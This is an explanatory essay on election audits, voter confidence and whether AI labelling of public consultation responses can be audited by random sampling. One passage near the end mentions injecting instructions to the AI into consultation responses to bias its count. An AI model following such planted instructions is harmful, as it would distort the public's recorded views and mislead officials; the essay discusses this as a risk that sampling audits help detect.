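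Large errors did lower confidence. In another experiment, respondents imagined that a candidate had won by 1,000 votes and that an audit had then changed the count by 10, 100 or 500 votes. Confidence was 0.05 lower with 100 votes than with 10, and 0.15 lower with 500. This reaction is sensible, because an error half the size of the winner's lead suggests there could be others.

The researchers then showed each respondent three pairs of counties whose audits differed at random in six ways, and asked which county's results in each pair they would trust more. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a county, in percentage points.

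| Feature of the county's audit or election | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials posted the audit results publicly, instead of not sharing them | +22 | +23 | +24 |
| Officials gave the results to the media, instead of not sharing them | +18 | +17 | +19 |
| The audit covered 10% of ballots, instead of 1% | +15 | +18 | +12 |
| An outside contractor ran the audit, instead of local officials | +3 | +12 | −5 |
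| The audit found 100 discrepancies, instead of none | +1 | +7 | −4 |
| A Republican won, instead of a Democrat | −2 | +15 | −14 |

Publishing the results mattered most to both parties, and small discrepancies mattered little. Republicans even preferred audits that found 100 errors, perhaps because they thought an audit that found none was not thorough enough. Who won made little difference overall only because the two parties' preferences cancelled out.

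These results are not encouraging for risk-limiting audits, because people wanted auditors to check more ballots. The smallest share in the experiment, 1%, would be 30,000 ballots in an election with three million votes, at least twelve times as many as were checked in any audit in the Danish researchers' survey.

Loffredo and the same co-authors later concluded, in the abstract of the version accepted by *Public Opinion Quarterly*, that their findings support the expectation that audits increase trust. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that some kinds of audit inspire more trust than others. The choice between counties compared audits only with one another, and in the experiment that compared an audit with no audit, news of an audit alone had no effect.

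An audit can also create doubt among people who had none. In an honours thesis, *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results*, Gerenday (2022) combined national survey data with an experiment and found that audits, especially partisan ones, could lower confidence, particularly among Democrats and people whose candidate had won. State audit requirements were also a poor predictor of voters' confidence. Gerenday blamed the publicity around Arizona's review of the 2020 election, for which the Republican-controlled legislature had hired a private company, Cyber Ninjas, and said some voters had come to see audits as a way for the losing side to overturn a result. The Arizona review may also explain why Republicans in the Jaffe experiment preferred outside contractors and Democrats did not.

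### Showing people the audit

Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, tested different ways of presenting audit results in an experiment with Floridians who had voted in 2024, with samples of 1,088 and 1,351. One group viewed their own county's official audit report, and another used an interactive website for exploring Leon County's audit results and viewing images of individual ballots. A control group saw neither before answering questions about their confidence in elections in Leon County, their own county, Florida and the nation. Case and colleagues concluded that viewing an audit can raise confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive displays are promising.

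The comparison doesn't show why the website might do better. Most people who used it saw another county's election, while those who read a report saw their own. The audits also differed. According to Leon County's *Election Integrity* page, the county recounts every ballot on a second, separate system, while most Florida counties audit only a sample. People may have been responding to the full recount as much as to the website.

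The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports a larger experiment by university researchers. Between 25 October and 4 November 2024, more than 6,000 Americans saw a one-page graphic about a real audit in an example jurisdiction, or a graphic about recycling. The audit graphics explained the process, the results or both. All of them increased the share of people confident in that jurisdiction's elections. The one that explained the process in simple steps raised confidence most, and the one that gave only the results raised it least. Independents responded more than Republicans or Democrats.

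The graphics did not raise people's confidence in their own local elections, or in state or national ones. This is the right response, because an audit of one county gives almost no evidence about how another county counted its votes. A well-publicised audit in one place therefore can't make up for a missing or unpublished one elsewhere.

None of these experiments tested whether people can tell a good audit from a bad one. A website could have displayed Georgia's 2020 totals just as attractively with the eleven sheets missing. If a careless audit raised people's confidence as much as a sound one, the display would be persuading them without helping them judge the audit. Case and colleagues plan to test next whether the effect depends on the quality of the audit report.

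### Larger samples and better explanations

Dalela and colleagues suggest reading more ballots than the statistics require, or running a separate audit in each county. If three million votes came from 60 counties, each with a 10-point margin, a comparison audit in every county would take about 3,700 ballots, instead of 62 for a single statewide audit. That is about 0.1% of the votes, far below the 6.9% the typical participant wanted. Some counties would also have close results, and auditors would have to read many ballots there even if the statewide winner was never in doubt.

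Georgia counts whole batches of ballots by hand, which takes more counting than is statistically necessary but may look more convincing than a small sample. Workers counted more than a million ballots this way in November 2026, but no experiment has tested whether this reassured voters more than a small sample would have.

Another suggestion is to tell people who chose the sample size. Participants in the Danish researchers' survey said they would be more confident if the number came from a publicly available scientific paper, independent experts or an agreement between all the parties. They said existing law, a court decision or a recommendation from campaign groups would help less. The parties' agreement seems the most useful in a real dispute, because it would commit the eventual loser to the method in advance.

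Explaining the audit may also help. Verified Voting's *Bridging the knowledge gap* describes eight focus groups and a survey of 800 likely voters in early 2024. People broadly supported risk-limiting audits after learning about them, with notable shifts among Republicans and independents. But Verified Voting campaigns for these audits, and people can support an audit without believing its result.

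Showing people the work in person is slower but may reach more sceptical people. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections* describes two-hour tours of the election offices in Maricopa County, Arizona, in which officials show visitors the ballot vault and counting rooms and answer questions. Trust rose most among participants who were more sceptical beforehand. People who would never visit an election office are harder to reach this way.

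### From a survey to a disputed election

Survey experiments measure opinions minutes after people have read something they were paid to read. In a disputed election, people may never see the official explanation, or they may see it alongside weeks of accusations from politicians they trust.

Just before the 2024 election, Stagnaro and colleagues tested a more intensive effort by randomly assigning 871 conservative Republicans to an online course on either election security or the branches of government. The election course had about 24 lessons on topics such as the custody of ballots, with quizzes and an AI tutor, and participants earned bonuses for correct answers. It raised confidence in American elections by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 15 points among those who were sceptical at the start.

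Two weeks later, after Trump had won, about a third of the effect remained. That is a real change in a belief that earlier researchers had struggled to shift, but it took a long, paid course. The study also excluded people who didn't want to take part in lengthy research, so the participants were probably more open to new information than most Republicans.

The effect of a short message on trust fades faster. In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people an official video about election security, a video of Trump alleging fraud, or the official video followed by Trump's. The official video raised trust even when Trump's came after it, and Trump's alone lowered trust. A week later, none of the videos had a detectable effect. It is some comfort that the fraud video's effect faded, but a politician who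 disputes a result will usually repeat the claim many times.

The most realistic test had the most discouraging results. During the 2024 election campaign, researchers led by Thad Kousser used a machine learning model to identify about 148,000 voters around Houston, Texas, who were likely to be conservative and sceptical of elections. They sent about half of them, chosen at random, videos, text messages, television spots, online advertisements and postcards about how officials enforce the laws that protect Texas elections. A month after the messages began, the researchers measured trust among about 6,400 of the 148,000 voters. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that the messages raised neither turnout nor general confidence, and didn't change beliefs about how often non-citizens vote. They may have slightly raised trust in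 voting by mail.

The Houston messages suggest that gains seen in a survey may largely disappear when people are free to ignore the message. But those messages were not about audits, so they don't show that news of an audit would fail in the same way. Kousser also worked on the graphics experiment, in which every version of the audit summary raised confidence.

Even the best presentation of an audit can only show what the auditors checked. The Boulder County Republicans who refused to certify Colorado's results in November 2026 objected partly to things the audit didn't cover, such as signature checks, so a clearer graphic would not have satisfied them.

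## Which AI-produced conclusions are enough like a vote count to be checked this way?

Governments have begun to use AI to count opinions in public consultations, in which they publish a plan, invite comments and later report what people said. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that had sorted 200,000 written responses by theme. If officials announce that most responses opposed a plan, a sceptic might want to check the claim by reading a random sample of responses, as election auditors do with ballots.

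### What a sample depends on

Auditors can confirm a winner from a few dozen ballots because elections meet several conditions. Everyone agrees which ballots make up the record, because the manifest lists them. Only people on the electoral roll can cast a ballot, and each can cast only one. Anyone who can read can tell whom a ballot is for. The law fixes in advance what counts as a vote, which is why the hand counters in Takoma Park accepted marks outside the oval.

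One misread ballot barely changes the total, so only a widespread error can change the winner, and a random sample is good at finding widespread errors. If the sample leaves doubt, people can settle the matter by counting every ballot by hand.

The table applies these conditions to three claims that an AI system might make after reading the responses to a plan.

| Condition | "Most responses opposed the plan" | "People agreed on these points" | "This plan would work best" |
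|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed record | Yes, if officials keep every response | Yes, if officials keep every response | No, people dispute which evidence belongs in it |
| A known set of people entitled to be in it | Rarely | Rarely | Does not apply |
| Units anyone can read | Yes | Yes | Only some |
| A fixed counting rule | Nearly, for agreeing or disagreeing | No | No |
| One wrong unit barely matters | Yes | Usually, though an omission can matter | No |
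| A full count settles it | Yes | No | No |

### Counting who was for and against

*Consult*, a record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, explains how another such tool works. A language model first labels each written response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists the topics raised, merges those that overlap and rewords them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". The model then goes back through the responses, assigns topics to each one and gives a reason for its choice. CAT instead has several models label each response and assigns a theme only if most of them agree.

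A label on a single response is equivalent to a cast vote record, because an auditor can draw a response, read it and check the label. If the tool labels 55% of the responses as opposed and 45% as in favour, the arithmetic is the same as for a comparison audit with a 10-point margin. Sixty random responses with correct labels would confirm, at a 5% risk limit, that the opponents were ahead. Scattered errors in both directions would hardly change the total. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports that the tool's performance had a negligible impact on how themes ranked in a Scottish consultation.

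The counting rule is less settled than in an election. Someone who writes that they would support a plan if the government paid for it could count as either for or against. Officials could write a rule for these cases before the count, but sorting responses into themes requires many more such decisions. The Department for Transport's evaluation describes ground truth as "slippery" because experts legitimately disagree about what a response means.

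The department's guidance therefore recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" rather than exact percentages. This avoids false precision, but it leaves an auditor with nothing definite to test, because nobody can say how many responses make a view dominant. An auditor could disprove a false claim that more than half of the responses opposed a plan.

Members of the public who want to audit a total also need to see the responses. Consult's labels and reasons help officials trace a total back to the text, but its dashboards are for policy makers and experts, according to the project description *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. *Published responses*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, shows one way to make responses public. The department received more than 300 submissions on rules for high-risk AI and put most of them online,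 after removing some personal information. An outsider can count the published submissions but not those whose senders refused publication, so the outsider can be sure of a majority only if the lead is larger than the number missing.

### Summaries of common ground

Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, turns people's statements and votes into a report on their themes and areas of agreement. Jigsaw describes its use in a large public conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, one part of the summary cites the statements behind it, so readers can check the original text and the vote counts.

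These links make it easy to catch a distorted or invented statement. But the software chooses the citations, so relying on them is like auditing an election with ballots that the voting machine picked. A reader can confirm that every cited statement supports the summary without learning whether hundreds of others contradict it.

A better test would be for readers to draw statements at random from the record and check whether the summary covers them. If 5% of the statements raise a particular concern, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The Department for Transport does something similar when CAT produces a list of themes. Officials read a random sample that they estimate is large enough to make them about 95% confident that no main theme is missing.

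Such a test will usually miss rare concerns. If five people out of 10,000 point out that a plan would close the only road to a hospital, a sample of 60 has about a 3% chance of including any of them. Those five responses may be the most useful in the consultation, whereas five votes seldom matter in an election. CAT is meant to find rare themes as well as common ones, and a small sample can't show whether it found them all.

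The wording of a summary can also mislead people who check its numbers. Sensemaker labels agreement on each subtopic from "high" to "low" by working out how much of the subtopic counts as common ground and comparing the result with the other subtopics. "High" therefore means high for that conversation, not necessarily that nearly everyone agreed. Even someone who read every statement would only produce a second summary, and there would be no rule for deciding which of the two was right.

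### Judgments about causes, forecasts and policy

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. Suppose an AI system had produced those estimates. Nobody could check the first one by examining a sample of 60 prevented deaths. The figure depends on how many households would switch to electric appliances, how much cleaner the air would become and how that would affect people's health. Experts can disagree about which studies to use at each step, so there is also no agreed record to check the estimate against.

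People can check some forecasts against what happens, though usually only after the decision. Nobody will ever be able to check this one, because the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Even with a perfect forecast, the board would still have had to decide how much cost to homeowners the health benefits were worth.

### One false step in 200

Suppose an AI system reaches a conclusion through 200 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. A reader who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 190 for a 95% chance. By contrast, if a scanner misreads one ballot in 200, the winner's lead changes by at most one percentage point.

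An error rate that is harmless in a count can ruin an argument that needs every step to be right. If each step of a 200-step argument independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%. Checking 20 steps and finding no mistakes raises that chance only to about 16%.

Few arguments outside mathematics depend so completely on every step. Three separate studies might support the claim that cleaner air prevents asthma, and the claim could still hold if one of them were wrong. A reader can also do better than checking steps at random by starting with those that look weakest or matter most, but someone has to know which steps those are. Election auditors don't have this problem because every ballot counts the same, so they can choose ballots at random.

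### Splitting an argument into small claims

An AI system or its critics could break an argument into claims short enough for people to check one at a time. If the argument had 200 steps, 200 volunteers could each check one, covering the whole argument instead of a sample. Suppose each volunteer has a one in five chance of overlooking a false step. If three people check every step and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three overlook a given false step is 0.8%, and the whole argument takes 600 short checks. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

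Volunteers could check some steps in the air-quality estimate. Anyone could read the rules and confirm that the fees began at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The number of households expected to buy an electric model because of those fees is also a short claim, but that doesn't make it easier to check.

Splitting a conclusion into claims also can't show that the list of claims is complete. Even if all 200 claims are true, a missing one might have reversed the conclusion, for instance that the power grid couldn't supply the new appliances. An election audit has a similar weakness if a box is missing from the manifest, but observers can at least compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. A policy conclusion has no equivalent check, because nobody has a list of everything relevant to a policy.

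The claims together must also justify the conclusion, and volunteers who each see one claim can't judge whether they do. If the system that made the argument also splits it into claims, a doubtful assumption may end up inside a claim that looks too obvious to check.

### A consultation has no electoral roll

Even for a simple count of responses, sampling can't detect whether the responses are genuine. In late 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and vaping, including a proposal to restrict disposable vapes. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials rejected 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as the work of bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives figures from a study by the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, in which 81.3% opposed the restrictions with every response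 included, but 79.6% supported them once the rejected responses were removed.

An audit would have confirmed either result. At a 5% risk limit, BRAVO's rule would need an average of about 15 random responses to confirm the majority against the restrictions in the full set, and about 17 to confirm the majority for them in the smaller set. Both audits would be correct because each would test only the count of the record it was given, while the result depended on which responses belonged in that record.

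These crude bots ticked boxes and wrote nothing, and all but two of them answered only three questions. Their responses did not follow the path the form set for people filling it in by hand, and often arrived in rapid bursts from a few internet addresses. The officials were very probably right to reject them. But the same government had proposed the restrictions, and rejecting the responses reversed the apparent balance of opinion. Maani and Gilmore obtained the answers through a freedom of information request, but not the technical details behind the classification, so they could not verify it. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the episode as the first documented interference on this scale in a formal public health consultation.

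The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Regulations* (2026) points out that AI can make a flood of near-duplicate comments harder to recognise by writing a slightly different one for each person. The US tax agency had no policy for handling mass comments or comments written with AI. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* warns that foreign states could skew laws by flooding government inboxes with plausible submissions.

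Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in demand that officials or reputable outsiders had attributed to AI, including surges in consultations on local plans in the UK and on energy policy in Japan. In almost all of them, a language model wrote the text and a person submitted it. The collection can't show how much of each surge AI caused.

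A resident who uses AI to put a real opinion into words has as good a claim to be counted as a voter who uses a ballot-marking device. In 2026, supporters of a Sydney go-kart track at risk of losing its lease used AI to help write 3,682 submissions to the city council, almost all on the track's side. The previous record for a development application was 800, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The count is wrong when one person submits many responses, or submits them in other people's names without their knowledge.

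Officials can test for this by contacting a sample of the people named. Before the Los Angeles vote, more than 20,000 comments against the gas appliance rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning, though it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. The agency's staff wrote to a small number of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the comments, Government Technology reports. The agency decided that five replies were too few to support a conclusion. In an older test described by FedScoop, the Government Accountability Office contacted people who had supposedly commented on rules from ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, 5% to 30% of those who replied denied having commented.

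Unanswered emails are hard to interpret in such a test. In the Indian version of BRAVO, auditors count a missing ballot as evidence against the reported winner. If officials likewise treated every unanswered email as a fake comment, hardly any consultation would pass, but if they ignored unanswered emails, they would miss fake senders whose addresses never reply.

Checking identities when people submit would work better. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes a section on verifying electronic submissions to federal agencies, though its stated purpose is to help agencies manage mass comments without discouraging them. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the services most exposed to flooding. They prefer this to fees and similar hurdles, which can also keep out people with genuine requests. An identity check could limit each person to one response,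 as an electoral roll does, but it might discourage people who don't want the government to know their views. Elections avoid this problem by checking the voter's identity and then keeping the vote secret.

RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of public participation, proposes changing what officials count. Some tools look for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree, so ten thousand letters with the same message would register as the view of one group. To cheat, someone would have to invent many people who disagree about everything except that message. The method would have defeated the vape bots, which all took the same side. But language models can write in many different voices at little cost. RadicalxChange expects checks on where submissions come from to catch invented people, so the tools would still need something like a voter roll.

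A consultation record can be unrepresentative even if none of its responses are fake. In the vaping consultation, people aged 45 to 54 made up 24.3% of the individuals who responded but 13.2% of the population. Only 248 respondents were aged 13 to 17, although much of the consultation was about stopping teenagers from vaping. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny.

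The Department for Transport warns that because respondents to a consultation choose themselves, the share who raise a theme is not the share of the public who hold that view. Elections also leave out people who stay at home, but by law the votes cast decide who wins, and consultations have no such rule. An audit could confirm that 79.6% of the accepted responses supported restricting disposable vapes, but ministers would still need a well-designed opinion poll to learn whether the public did.

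## Could citizens confirm an AI's count of public opinion by reading a sample?

An audit can test whether an AI system labelled the accepted responses to a consultation correctly, but it can't fix a consultation that bots have flooded. The UK government increasingly relies on such labels. Its tool Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, according to *Innovation and prototyping*, a page on the government's digital plans. All central departments are due to get it from 2027, subject to further testing. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the Department for Transport has rolled out its own tool, CAT.

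### How the government tested its tools

Both tools draw up a list of themes, which officials edit and approve, and then label each response with the themes that apply. The tests below compare the AI's labels with a person's.

The usual measure is the F1 score. For each response, the evaluators count the themes that appear in both the AI's list and the person's list, double that count and divide it by the combined length of the two lists. If the AI picks themes A and B and the person picks A, B and C, the score is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. Scores range from 0 for lists with no themes in common to 1 for identical lists. The AI's overall F1 score is the average over all responses.

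In early 2025, six expert reviewers checked how Consult, an AI tool, had labelled more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They left its labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and the F1 score was 0.76, according to Digital Government Hub. The evaluators thought the ranking of themes had hardly changed, but the top two swapped places in the question they chose as an illustration. The reviewers' corrections lowered the count for Consult's top theme from 318 responses to 250 and raised the count for its second theme from 277 to 329.

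The second test used the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales, which received over 50,000 responses. The government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, says that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The comparison favours Consult, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. *Insights*, a page by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, gives a fairer figure. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

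In the largest test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions from the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on reforming disability benefits. Two people separately reviewed each of the first 17,000 responses, and one person reviewed each of the rest. According to the Incubator for AI's evaluation (2025), single reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged 73% of the time, while the pairs ended up with identical labels 65% of the time.

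| Test | People who checked | Could they see the AI's labels? | F1 score, AI and people | F1 score, people and each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 6 expert reviewers | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water review | 2 groups of experts | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 125 reviewers | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, live consultations | Social researchers | Yes | 0.93 | Not reported |
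| CAT, blind test | Researchers and paid online workers | No | 0.75 | Not reported |

### Reviewers who can see the answer

In every test of Consult in the table, reviewers saw the AI's labels and ticked or unticked boxes. People shown labels this way tend to accept them, which psychologists call anchoring.

When reviewers start from the AI's labels, the AI also appears to agree with them more than they agree with one another. Suppose the AI labels a response A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer's list scores 0.8 against the AI's, but the two reviewers' lists score only 0.67 against each other. This would happen even if both reviewers were careful and had good reasons for their changes.

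If the two groups in the water figures kept 64% and 69% of the AI's labels, and 83% of the labels were kept by at least one group, then about 50% must have been kept by both. The groups gave identical labels to 55% of responses, so in roughly nine out of ten of those cases they agreed because both had kept the AI's answer.

The Department for Transport ran the only blind test in the table. People labelled 9,100 responses without seeing CAT's labels, and CAT's F1 score was 0.75. In live consultations, social researchers corrected CAT's labels for 720 responses, and the score was 0.93. Anchoring probably explains part of the gap, but the two tests used different questions and readers. Paid online workers did most of the blind labelling. For the three blind questions that the department's own researchers labelled, the scores were between 0.71 and 0.90.

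The researchers' own labels for those three questions also show signs of anchoring. For one question, two researchers separately labelled the same 50 responses. Their kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.77. For the other two questions, each researcher labelled one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's finished labels, and kappa was 0.99. The questions differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, but it suggests that people defer to a colleague's labels, not only a machine's.

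On the question that both researchers labelled separately, CAT agreed with people less (kappa of 0.60) than they agreed with each other (0.77). The claim that AI agrees with people as well as people agree with each other is based mainly on tests in which the people were online workers or had seen the AI's answers.

The department also reports that CAT and people agreed on more than 92% of individual labels, but this figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes themes that neither ticked. If a list has 20 themes and two readers each tick two, with none in common, they agree on the other 16, or 80%, without agreeing on any theme in the response.

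### Who checked, and who else could have

The teams that built the tools also evaluated them. The Incubator for AI tested Consult, and the Department for Transport tested CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, which had helped to develop it. Officials labelled the Scottish responses, and the disability benefits evaluation doesn't identify its 125 reviewers. The incubator asked 144 members of the public for their opinion of Consult, and they mostly supported it, but they didn't check its labels.

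The evaluations publish scores and counts but not the responses or the reviewers' labels, so outsiders could not repeat any of these checks from them alone. The code for Consult is open, so a programmer can see how it works, but nobody can check a particular count without the responses.

The water review could have produced an open record. Its organisers warned people that they might publish the content of responses without names, and let them mark parts as confidential, according to the Independent Water Commission. In October 2025 an MP asked the government to publish the submissions, and the minister replied that this was for the Commission to decide (Hardy, 2025, *Independent Water Commission*).

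Outside checks may soon matter more, because officials are likely to check fewer labels themselves. The Department for Transport concluded from its results that reviewing CAT's labels should be optional, and that officials' time was better spent on the list of themes. CAT gives a range of uncertainty for each theme, but this covers only how much the figures would vary with a different set of responses. For a question with 25,600 answers, the average in one of the department's consultations, the range would be less than one percentage point either side, even if the AI had mislabelled thousands of those answers.

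### A citizen audit, step by step

Suppose officials announce that an AI system has read 100,000 responses to a plan and found 55% opposed and 45% in favour. They could let the public test that claim in much the same way as an election result.

Officials would first publish every response they had counted, numbered and without names. This list serves as the ballot manifest, so it must include every response counted in the announced figure and no others. In the water review, the Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns and 1,605 through the official online form. A random sample of 600 from the whole set would contain about 19 from the form. Officials would have to say whether their claim covered all the responses or only some.

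Some responses are too personal to publish. The disability benefits consultation, for example, drew campaign responses about how losing a benefit would affect the writer's life. Readers could examine these in a supervised room, as auditors do with ballots. If officials withheld a response completely, the auditors would count it against the claim, as they do a missing ballot in the Indian version of BRAVO.

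Officials would also publish the AI's label for each response, so that anyone could add up the labels. They would publish the instructions that readers follow in unclear cases too. As in an election audit, they would then publish hashes of all these files before anyone rolled dice for the seed, so that any later change could be detected.

The sample has to be random, not a selection of the cases where the AI's confidence was lowest. The Department for Transport had hoped to use the model's confidence to find possible errors, but that confidence appeared to be near its maximum for every label, including those that human reviewers rejected.

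Readers would then see the question and one response at a time, without the AI's label, and mark each response as opposed, in favour or unclear. Groups on both sides of the issue could nominate readers, as the parties do in Colorado. The readers would follow BRAVO's rule with a 5% risk limit, treating an opposed response like a ballot for Alice, one in favour like a ballot for Bob and an unclear one like a blank. If the AI's split is right and the readers make no mistakes, they would need about 600 responses on average to confirm that opponents outnumbered supporters.

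If the running number never reaches 20, the readers would eventually have to read everything. At one minute each, 100,000 responses would take almost 1,700 hours. Officials might prefer to withdraw the claim and say opinion was too evenly divided to call. Before the audit starts, they should say which they will do, because otherwise they could drop an audit that was going badly and keep repeating the original figure.

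Some published figures are unsuitable for sampling. The water review asked people who chose "other" as their top priority to explain, and 361 did. The Commission reported that 19% mentioned nationalisation and 16% mentioned safe and clean water, a difference of about 11 responses. Anyone with access could read all 361 in an afternoon, but if readers disagreed with the AI about even 10% of them, the 36 disputed labels would be more than enough to change the order.

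### When readers make random mistakes

Auditors rarely disagree about who a ballot is for, but readers often disagree about free text. In an early test of Consult described by DSIT, two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided the correct answers. The advisers and the AI each agreed with the senior colleague about 85% of the time on whether a response was for or against the proposal. On themes, the advisers agreed with the senior colleague 70% to 73% of the time and with each other 62%. The advisers also skipped responses or put labels in the wrong place in 29 of 1,200 cases.

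Members of the public would probably do worse on themes. In the Department for Transport's blind test, three online workers labelled each of more than 8,000 responses. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was between 0.34 and 0.54, depending on the question. Labelling responses as for or against is easier, so a citizen audit should start with that.

Random mistakes by readers make an audit longer but don't push its risk above the limit. Suppose readers mislabel 10% of responses on each side. Of every 100 responses, 55 are opposed, and readers label 49.5 of these correctly. They also mark 4.5 of the 45 supporters as opposed, so they count 54 opponents instead of 55. The lead shrinks from ten points to eight, and a smaller lead takes more reading to confirm. If opinion were evenly split, mistakes like these would leave the count evenly split, so the 5% risk limit still holds.

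The table gives the average number of responses needed. The third column keeps the multipliers 1.1 and 0.9, and the fourth uses multipliers that match the smaller lead, for example 1.08 and 0.92 when readers misread 10% of responses.

| Responses mislabelled at random | Opposed, as readers would label them | Responses needed, original multipliers | Responses needed, adjusted multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
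| None | 55% | about 600 | about 600 |
| 10% | 54% | about 1,000 | about 950 |
| 15% | 53.5% | about 1,500 | about 1,200 |
| 20% | 53% | about 3,000 | about 1,700 |

With a 25% error rate, the product of the original multipliers would never be expected to reach 20, so the auditors should allow for mistakes when they choose the multipliers, before reading any responses. A method such as ALPHA, which changes its bets as the evidence comes in, would make most of this adjustment automatically. At a minute per response, 60 volunteers could read even 1,700 responses in about half an hour.

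When readers' mistakes are random, having each person read a different response is more efficient than giving each response to three readers and taking the majority view. If each reader independently makes errors 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the audit needs about 680 responses instead of 950. But with three readers per response, that takes more than 2,000 readings instead of 950.

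Having two people read some of the same responses still helps estimate the error rate. If each reader independently makes errors on 10% of responses, the two will disagree on about 18% of them, and if each makes errors on 20%, they will disagree on about 32%.

### When the mistakes lean one way

Mistakes that favour one side are much more dangerous because reading more responses doesn't remove them. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 responses support the plan and 4,800 oppose it. If readers mistake 15% of the supporters for opponents (780 responses) but only 5% of the opponents for supporters (240), they will count 4,800 − 240 + 780 = 5,340 opponents, an apparent majority of 53.4%.

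These readers get about 10% of all responses wrong, roughly the same as in the second row of the table. But their sample would show the wrong winner, and a larger sample would show it more clearly. The running number would probably reach 20, and the audit would confirm a false claim. Reading all 10,000 responses would give the same wrong answer. A risk limit accounts for chance in which responses are sampled, but not for mistakes in how people read them.

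Mistakes can favor one side for ordinary reasons. A reader who misses the sarcasm in "Great idea, close our only bus route" will count an opponent as a supporter, while supporters seldom write sarcasm that could be mistaken for opposition. Instructions can also bias the count, for instance by telling readers to count everyone who supports a plan with conditions as an opponent.

AI labels also tend to err in one direction. Reviewers in the disability benefits test added themes to Consult's labels 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so Consult seems to assign too few. CAT erred in the other direction in its blind test. It found 90% of the themes that people had identified, but 29% of the themes it assigned were ones that people had not. In the Scottish question where the top two themes swapped places, reviewers removed the leading theme 84 times and added it 16 times, but removed the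 second theme 18 times and added it 70 times.

In the disability benefits consultation, reviewers changed the AI's labels on 27.0% of responses from disabled people and 27.6% of responses from others. These similar rates suggest that the AI was not biased by disability, but they don't show whether it misread opponents of the reforms more often than supporters. Someone could also try to bias the count deliberately by writing instructions to the AI into a response, a risk that the Department for Transport says it is testing for. Human readers would not follow those instructions, so their reading of a random sample should expose the mislabelling if it was widespread.

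Comparing two readers won't reveal a lean they share, because they will agree on the wrong answer. This is the best reason for both sides to nominate readers. The two groups could label the same sample separately, and the audit would confirm the claim only if both running numbers reached 20. If the supporters' readers tended to see support and found 53% opposed, while the opponents' readers found 57%, the audit would need about 1,700 responses for the supporters' number to reach 20. A dishonest group could block any confirmation by marking everything as support, but its labels would be public and shown beside the responses.

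Auditors can also require a larger lead. If everyone agrees that misreading could shift the result by at most three points, the readers can test whether more than 53% are opposed, instead of more than 50%. The multipliers become 0.55/0.53 and 0.45/0.47, and the audit takes about 3,700 responses on average even when readers find exactly 55% opposed. An audit under this rule could not confirm a reported majority of 52%, however many responses they read.

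### Using the AI's labels to read less

The audit described so far uses the AI only to supply the claim. A comparison audit would also use the AI's label for each response, much as ballot-comparison audits use cast vote records. Readers would still label responses without seeing the AI's labels, and a program would then compare the two sets.

Say readers label 400 random responses. In 36 of them the AI had marked an opponent where the readers found a supporter, and in 24 it had marked a supporter where they found an opponent. The AI overstated opposition by 12 responses in 400, or three points, so the corrected estimate of opposition is 52% instead of 55%. The margin of error is about 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 if the readers had ignored the AI's labels. True opposition could easily be below 50%, so the readers can't confirm yet that a majority is opposed.

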